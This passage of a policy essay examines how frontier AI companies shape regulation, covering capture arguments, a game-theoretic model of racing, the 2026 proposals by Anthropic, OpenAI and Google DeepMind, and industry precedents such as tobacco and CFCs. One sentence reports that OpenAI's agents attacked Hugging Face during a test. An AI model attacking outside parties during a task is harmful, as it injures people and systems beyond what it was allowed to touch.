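Companies can also shape regulation by influencing what lawmakers accept as knowledge about safety. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety and privacy techniques can help them do this even when the techniques work as advertised. The paper borrows legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Privacy tools may help a company avoid a law, for example by replacing personal data with synthetic data, which privacy statutes arguably do not cover. Safety tests may help it change a law that is still being written.

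Yew and Judge's main example is the claim that the science of testing AI models is too young for binding law. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Writing about California's SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies' voluntary safety policies use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yew and Judge argue that the companies present the tests as rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for binding law, and that further research on the tests then reinforces the voluntary system.

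Yew and Judge offer a conceptual argument and do not show that it changed any lawmaker's mind. Companies may also have an innocent reason to prefer rules they can shape, since a company can replace a faulty test within weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. Anthropic's objection in 2024 was at least not permanent, since its June 2026 proposal would make independent testing compulsory.

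A call for more evidence becomes a delaying tactic when no evidence would satisfy those making it. The tobacco industry made this tactic famous. A company can show it is sincere by stating what finding would change its position, releasing the data it holds, and citing good evidence when regulators ask for its views. Its responses to regulators leave a public record.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from ten federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based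 policymaking", and they describe those calls as a potential delaying tactic.

The same result counts against a different theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments, although companies could still do it in private meetings. Their business category includes every firm that commented, not just AI developers, so the study is weak evidence about the five AGI companies. It also does not show whether the citations influenced any agency.

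### Does Anthropic use fear to shut out rivals?

In October 2025, when David Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. He made the same charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan in November 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Using Yandle's terms, he described the bootleggers as AI executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

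The best evidence for the charge is that the law has come to resemble Anthropic's own practices. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a similar safety framework, so Anthropic had little to change. Dickinson describes this as a general pattern in technology, in which dominant companies present their internal practices as best practice, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to follow them.

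Anthropic's leaders also have a long record of designing regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote while he was still at OpenAI, proposed that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies under government supervision. Clark made the proposal before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have invented his interest in regulation to protect its market share. A skeptic could still say that the proposal would let companies choose a lenient regulator.

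Anthropic replies by pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers. As Amodei noted when he answered Sacks, SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act makes a similar distinction. A start-up like the one in the table would pay nothing. Amodei also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, which gives it a commercial reason not to harm them. The wider record also supports him. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because he fears capture, but he writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory protection from competition in recent decades.

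Exemptions can shrink over time, however. Ball warns that a threshold based on today's frontier models will later cover far more models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. This is a good objection to thresholds that count only computing power, but it is much weaker against a revenue threshold, because a company that earns $50 million stays exempt however powerful its models become. Anthropic's June proposal also has a financial threshold, so cheaper computing alone would not bring small firms under it.

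The accusers have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and his firm. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points out that Andreessen's campaign against AI rules benefits the firm's very large AI portfolio. That benefit does not show that he is wrong.

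Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration later discussed government review of powerful models before their release, an idea its own officials had once mocked. This is harder for Sacks to explain. The officials had no wish to protect Anthropic's market share, so they presumably saw some other reason for review, unless Anthropic had frightened them too. On the evidence so far, Anthropic does promote rules modeled on its own practices, but the claim that it wants to shut out start-ups is weak.

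### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics in civil society complain of almost the opposite, that fear has brought the companies too little regulation. They say warnings about human extinction draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that older industries asked for more proof of harm, whereas AI executives talk up future dangers to make present ones look small and to make it seem that only the makers of AI can control it. He overstates the contrast, since statements collected by Yew and Judge show that OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for more research before strict laws.

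Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. A 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

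The sequence does not show that the first event caused the last. European leaders also worried about falling behind the United States and China, which was reason enough to want lighter rules. Kayser-Bril admits he is guessing about motives. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on a plan.

Two studies count against the charge of diversion. Birhane and colleagues found 11 arguments in news coverage, none of which concerned extinction, although the articles they studied covered the months around Britain's 2023 AI summit, where extreme risks were a main subject. But they were looking for arguments that justify weak regulation, so they could have missed a diversion, which works by changing the subject. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on the public in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United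 States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Lawmakers may respond differently, because they have time for only a few bills.

The companies that lobby hardest against regulation are often not the ones that warn about extinction. Transformer names Meta, IBM and Andreessen as opponents of AI rules, and none of them is known for such warnings. Companies that wanted no rules would also take a risk by using talk of catastrophe as a diversion, since that talk led to SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the industry acted in bad faith, because the government had let industry expertise lead its work on AI safety and large parts of the industry then fought even this narrow bill. This opposition is good evidence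 that many companies prefer voluntary safety work to binding law, but it does not show that they raised the subject of catastrophe to avoid other laws.

### When shaping a rule is a way of resisting it

A company can accept that it will be regulated and still resist by influencing the rules so that they restrict it less. Telling whether a company has done this requires knowing what lawmakers would have decided without its influence, which is often impossible.

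California's 2018 privacy law shows that the same lobbying can look like acceptance of regulation when the result is compared with having no law, and like resistance when it is compared with a stricter alternative. A wealthy real estate developer had paid for a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own law to head it off. Dickinson writes that industry groups lobbied "not to kill the bill, but to shape it", and that they won favorable definitions and exceptions. The companies accepted new duties and users gained new rights, but the lobbying had made the rules weaker than those in the measure that voters might have passed.

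Outsiders see much the same private meetings, proposed wording and technical advice in both cases. An engineer who wants to fix a bad definition and a lobbyist who wants a loophole might propose the same sentence. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than lawmakers do. Some of their advice is correct and improves the bill.

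Proposals to change who must comply deserve particular suspicion. Several interviewees said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models, which would move the duties from developers to their customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this shift can reduce safety, even though it can sound like a sensible way to focus on actual harm. In the model, one firm builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular field. A weak safety standard that binds only the second firm can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, whereas suitable standards for both firms can improve both safety and performance. A developer that asks to be left out of such a rule is resisting it, even if it publicly supports the bill.

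A company that asks lawmakers to require what it already does is harder to judge. Such a law requires almost no change from the company at the time, and the company may be hoping to prevent a stricter one. But the law would still bind the company if competition later made the practice expensive, whereas it could drop a voluntary policy.

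## The argument that the companies have reason to accept binding rules

A company that fears an AI disaster may still build as fast as it can, because if it slowed down alone, a less worried rival would take the lead. The company would lose customers and influence, and the disaster might happen anyway. A law that slowed every company would remove this problem. On this view, even a company that depends heavily on AGI can gain from a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule restricts its competitors too.

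Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI development as models improve was "in everyone's interest".

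### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies each choose to develop new models slowly or fast. A score measures how good the outcome is for a company, counting its profits, its position against its rival and the chance of a disaster. If both go slow, each scores 3. If both go fast, each scores 2, because the extra danger outweighs the earlier income. If only one goes fast, it scores 4 and the slow one scores 1.

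| The company's own score | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slow | 3 | 1 |
| It goes fast, with no law | 4 | 2 |
| It goes fast and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

With no law, each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 against a slow rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both companies therefore go fast and score 2, although each would score 3 if both went slow. Promising each other to go slow doesn't help, because each would do better by breaking the promise.

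A legal penalty of 2 points for going fast makes going slow the better choice, whatever the rival does. Going slow now scores 3 against a slow rival, where going fast would score 2, and 1 against a fast rival, where going fast would score 0. Both companies therefore go slow, avoid the penalty and score 3, so the law that restricts them leaves each one point better off.

The average penalty for going fast has to exceed the one point a company gains by it. A penalty of half a point would leave both companies racing and reduce their scores to 1.5, which is worse than having no law. A penalty of 2 would also fail if inspectors caught only 40% of violations, because it would average 0.8 per violation. A company that wants a law for this reason should also want inspectors and heavy fines, so one that asks for the law but fights the inspections probably has some other motive.

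The companies might try to reach the same result through a private agreement. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and breaking a private agreement carries no penalty unless the companies create one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support.

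### Leaders and outsiders

The companies may not be equally matched. Suppose one is ahead and expects an open race to be worth 3.5 to it instead of 2. The law would still give it only 3, so it would prefer no law. Its rival might expect just 0.5 from the race and want the law badly. A company could therefore stop supporting a law once it pulled ahead, even if it thought AI was as dangerous as before.

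A leading company might still support a law that kept it ahead. If going slow together gave the leader a payoff of 3.6 and its rival 2.4, both would prefer that to the open race. Amodei similarly wrote that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His support for such a law could come from real fear, a wish to stay ahead, or both.

The argument also requires the companies to fear a disaster. A company that thinks the danger is small might score a joint slowdown below 2, and then it would gain nothing from the law. Companies could differ on this. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes a June interview with the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did express support for Amodei's September essay, according to *The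 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto), but he didn't have to give anything up to do so.

A rival the law does not cover is a bigger problem. Suppose the law binds an American company but not a Chinese one. The Chinese company faces no penalty, so it goes fast. The American company now scores 1 if it obeys and 0 if it does not, but it would have scored 2 with no law. It has a good reason to fight the law, even if it would have welcomed one that covered both companies.

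Amodei would slow China by other means, chiefly by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the game, this would reduce what the Chinese company could gain by going fast, but it would not make that company go slow. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would instead use access to American customers as leverage, eventually requiring foreign models to pass American tests before anyone could sell them in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval for market access alone. China has called for a global organization open to all countries, rather than one led by the United States.

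How much China matters depends on how long the slowdown would last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) says it would take many years to make the risk very small. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Amodei is right, a company could accept a purely domestic law without falling behind China. Amodei also wrote that countries and companies need not take his proposed steps strictly in order, so he doesn't insist on a deal with China first.

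### What the companies' leaders asked for in 2026

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation within about five weeks in June and July 2026. All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* pointed out, but they disagreed about who should be able to stop a release.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A government agency or a government-authorized private evaluator would test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model presented an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse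 its release. The government could not use this power for other purposes, and the law would include protections against political favoritism.

Amodei explained that he had favored transparency rules while the dangers were hard to specify, because a detailed law might have missed the most serious ones. He changed his position after Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations. In the game, such fines could make racing unprofitable even for a very large company.

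*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios later described the blocking power as immediate, but Anthropic's summary is less definite, since it allows policymakers to begin with a "lighter-touch approach" and adapt it as models become more capable. A government that followed this advice could start with much less than the FAA's authority.

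Altman proposed an international forum in the *Financial Times* on July 1. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him saying it could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", which is much the same reasoning as in the two-company game. The US-led forum would set standards, assess risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Axios described this as a certification system that rewards participants with access to models and markets.

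Governments could therefore shut out those who broke the rules, but the plan did not clearly let them stop a company from training a model. SiliconANGLE also noted that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium plant much more easily than they can tell what a company is training inside a data center. OpenAI's leaders had earlier called for a stronger body, an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

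OpenAI's plan for the United States was also weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI proposed the framework that would let CAISI evaluate a model but not block it. Anthropic published its stricter plan eight days later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wanted a standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. He expected AI companies to provide most of its money and its board to include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became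 serious enough.

At first, then, the watchdog Hassabis proposed could not stop anyone. It would gain that power only if someone decided that the tests worked, and the companies would help design the early tests. Hassabis wanted the watchdog to develop its own secret tests later, so that companies could not tailor their models to pass. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

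At the end of July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) emphasized the need to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

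The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praised this distinction but also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the wording played down the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

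Support differed between companies. In an early count quoted by Zvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Researchers at Meta also signed, but Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Many signatories owned shares that might lose value in a slowdown, which makes their signatures better evidence of real concern than a corporate statement. However, tools that governments may never use are only a small threat to the value of those shares.

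In September, Amodei went further than the letter by calling for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had since become convinced that extra time was now useful, because AI was speeding up the creation of new AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

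His plan had three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators; democratic countries and their AI companies would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress; and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws can take time. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace, but the two governments with the most influence did not. Alberto reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

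OpenAI's position on government oversight was also changing. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in early September that Altman had called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Unlike voluntary review, mandatory rules prevent a reckless competitor from opting out, though they need not include a power to block models.

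Amodei's November proposal would give government the most power of any of these. His June plan dealt mainly with releasing models, but the later one would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and that an agency could extend the proposed wait before a company uses such a model to help build its successor. A law that covered only releases would not restrict a company that speeds up its research with a model it never sells.

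### Liability, trust, recruitment and legal purpose

One reason for the companies to accept binding rules that does not depend on the game is the risk of lawsuits. A company that has met an official safety standard can point to it as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a law can go further by protecting companies that comply. A developer that fears enormous claims might accept strict rules in return for such protection. Amodei has rejected that exchange, writing in a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. His proposal would therefore cost Anthropic more than a law that protected compliant companies.

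Public trust is another reason for companies to accept binding rules, since a rival's accident could turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. Amodei wrote in June of a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, and said people were worried because the risks were real, not because the industry had marketed itself badly.

The backlash could also produce rules the companies like much less. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A company might sincerely prefer Amodei's rules to no rules and hope those rules would make a ban less likely.

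Skilled researchers can choose where to work, and some care about safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if Amodei is right, competition for researchers mainly gives companies a reason to adopt good practices voluntarily. It gives them a reason to support a law only if staff would leave a company that opposed one.

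Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, so their managers can support a costly rule more easily than those of an ordinary company. They can justify the loss to shareholders by pointing to the company's stated purpose. But they could also decide that staying ahead of competitors serves that purpose better than supporting the rule. Anthropic's directors may be somewhat more willing than most to accept a loss, since the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of them.

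### Do these statements cost the companies anything?

A company can safely ask for strict rules if it doubts that lawmakers will pass any. Most of the 2026 proposals came when that doubt was reasonable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump in rejecting regulation. Calling for rules could also bring good publicity. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

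In the earlier example of a $1 trillion firm, a one-percentage-point change in a rule's chance of passing was worth $200 million. If the firm's public support raised the chance by that much, the firm would lose only 0.02% of its value on average, and good publicity could easily make up for that. Amodei's five principles do not seem to have alarmed investors. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day he published them, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, though other news may have affected the price.

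The companies also did have at least one bill to respond to, since the Great American AI Act was already under discussion by July. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. A company could use such a condition to avoid supporting any real bill, but Anthropic's is more believable because Bullock, who does not have an AI company's interest in the outcome, reached a similar conclusion.

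The best reply to the objection is that Anthropic has already started doing some of what it wants the law to require. According to Mynavi News, it has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, many of them from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps slow its progress somewhat, whether or not Congress ever acts. Even so, Anthropic released new frontier models in November, the same month Amodei renewed his call for slower progress.

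Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of its proposed compulsory wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too little. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to build its own successors. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, while the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could continue with older models while they waited. Anthropic has therefore accepted only a small part of the delay that it wants the law to impose on everyone, as one would expect from the two-company game.

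Companies may have more to lose by opening themselves to outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access much like an employee's, but Zvi reports that neither has fully provided it, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. They would probably raise the same concern about government inspectors. The concern is legitimate, but a law cannot stop companies from racing in secret unless inspectors can see what models the companies are training.

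## What other industries did when rules threatened their main product

If dependence on a product leads companies to resist regulation of it, companies that relied on a single product should have fought harder and longer than companies that sold many. Tobacco, leaded gasoline, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and nuclear power allow a rough test, because all four faced threatening rules and the companies involved depended on them to very different degrees.

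### Tobacco

In mid-December 1953, the heads of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the existence of their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. Their companies sold little besides tobacco at the time. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which argued that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

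By making the science look unsettled, the committee could give smokers a reason to keep smoking and lawmakers a reason to wait, without having to show that cigarettes were safe. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a strategy of producing scientific uncertainty, which depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and academic researchers. Trinity College's *Fake News* quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a document in the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* dates the document to 1969.

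The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over tobacco only in June 2009, more than 55 years after the Plaza meeting. It had claimed that authority in 1996, but the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had not granted it. Tens of millions of Americans smoked and tobacco-growing states had influence in Congress, so the campaign of doubt does not explain the whole delay.

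Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, changed its position in February 2000 and began asking for FDA regulation, a month before its side won in the Supreme Court. The change confused both supporters and opponents, according to *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before the 2009 law passed. Some public health advocates thought the company had legitimate reasons, while others saw only self-interest. In 2004 the company endorsed the bill that eventually became law, as the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* reports.

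Philip Morris's competitors complained that the law would strengthen the market leader, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. Their complaint had merit, because the law restricted advertising and made it harder to introduce new products, so smaller brands would struggle to win customers from Marlboro. Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and Reynolds American about 28%, Investor's Business Daily reported. Philip Morris said it wanted to remove uncertainty about regulation. It could have wanted both certainty and an advantage over competitors, since a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to want a version that suits it.

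Dependence on tobacco does not explain the change. In 2000, Philip Morris's parent company also owned Kraft Foods and Miller Brewing. By 2009 it had parted with both and depended almost entirely on tobacco, yet it still supported the law. Reynolds American was just as dependent on tobacco and opposed the law. The two companies differed much more in market position than in dependence.

The law also barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine, though it let the agency regulate what went into cigarettes and how companies marketed them. Philip Morris accepted a regulator with real powers on condition that the regulator could not close the business.

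Lawsuits led a weaker company to change its position. Liggett, the one major manufacturer that had missed the 1953 meeting, was one of the smallest by the 1990s. In 1997 it admitted that smoking causes cancer and settled with a group of states. It depended on cigarettes as much as its rivals did, but legal claims its rivals could survive might have bankrupted it.

### Leaded gasoline

General Motors (GM) and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive that prevents engine knock. Several workers died of lead poisoning that year, and some cities and states banned the fuel for a time. Sales resumed after a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban. In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) writes that the industry ignored early warnings and, as leaded gasoline became more profitable, financed scientists who were willing to support it.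 About 90% of American gasoline contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

In December 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits that required refiners to cut lead in stages. Ethyl sued. In January 1975, an appeals court panel threw out the rules as "arbitrary and capricious", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court reversed the panel in March 1976, holding that the EPA could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm. An AI regulator would need the same authority to prevent a first disaster.

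The lawsuit lasted just over two years, but Ethyl and its allies had already gained nearly half a century by dominating research on their own product. By the 1970s Ethyl had branched out into plastics and aluminum. The exact share of its revenue that came from lead is uncertain, but the company was still known for its lead business.

Ethyl's lawsuit doesn't clearly show that dependence leads to resistance, because other additive makers sued too, including DuPont, a huge chemical company for which lead was one product among many. DuPont could easily have survived losing its lead business, but it evidently thought the business was still worth a lawsuit, which costs little compared with years of sales.

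GM took a different course from Ethyl, the company it had created. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to Albemarle Paper in 1962, according to Type Investigations' *The Secret History of Lead* (2000). The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required much cleaner exhaust, and car makers chose to meet the standard with catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins. GM now needed unleaded gasoline to sell cars, and it no longer earned money from lead. Those business interests could explain its change of course even if it was no more worried about public health than before.

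New cars with catalytic converters steadily reduced the American market for lead additives, whatever Ethyl achieved in court. Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996, about 70 years after the first deaths. Refiners had other ways to prevent knocking, but none gave the additive makers a comparable business. In 2000, Type Investigations was still condemning companies for selling leaded gasoline in other countries.

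### CFCs

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, but CFCs brought in only a small share of its revenue. It had nearly a quarter of world production capacity in the mid-1970s (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* later put the market at $2.7 billion a year. A quarter of that would be about $675 million, slightly more than 2% of DuPont's total sales of around $30 billion in the late 1980s. This estimate is rough, but even at double the figure, DuPont would have depended far less on CFCs than the cigarette companies did on tobacco.

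DuPont still resisted regulation of CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont and other manufacturers put $3 million to $5 million into research and asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. The company also promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

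That promise set DuPont apart from the tobacco companies, because DuPont specified a finding that would change its policy. But DuPont would still decide which research was credible. The science was also much less certain than the evidence on smoking, so a request for more research was easier to defend.

Some companies that bought CFCs stopped using them before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer brands followed. Federal agencies then phased out most such uses, but European governments refused to copy the American rule. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American CFC manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the rule. The rule also left them with more factories than they needed, which held prices down for over a decade.

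When the EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight them. The threat soon faded because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped funding its research into substitutes. The lack of regulation was part of the reason there was no substitute. DuPont had found several candidates, but they were toxic or expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while ordinary CFCs remained legal.

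British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. One of them also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986, DuPont endorsed international limits.

By then the company had a commercial reason to want restrictions on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Refrigerator manufacturers could accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless a law restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe identify small producers, especially in developing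 countries, as the main losers.

DuPont still wanted a slow transition, over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups sought a complete phaseout of CFCs within about ten. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that required a 50% cut in production by 2000. Its support depended on American officials ensuring that European producers would not gain an advantage.

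The company kept resisting faster cuts after the treaty. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, cites a March 4, 1988 letter to senators in which the chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company stood by its 1975 commitment. It was not yet ready to stop production. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether, though it gave no date, according to *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* in the Los Angeles Times.

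A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe give less weight to the decision, because management had already concluded in 1986 that the company's future depended on substitutes. DuPont probably moved so quickly because of the new evidence, and it could afford to because of the substitutes. In 1991 it urged the EPA to speed up the phaseout, and the United States set an end date of 1995, 21 years after the first warning.

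Meanwhile DuPont shifted to defending HCFCs, which were among the substitutes it planned to sell and also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. It opposed strict limits on them and told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. It also misjudged some of its customers, as electronics firms switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that industries that used CFCs became more important once the treaty was in force.

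### Nuclear power

American companies accepted licensing of nuclear power from the start because it opened a new business to them. A 1946 law had made nuclear technology a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved each one twice, before construction and again before the owner loaded fuel. This was a blocking rule, but companies had no reactor business yet for it to restrict.

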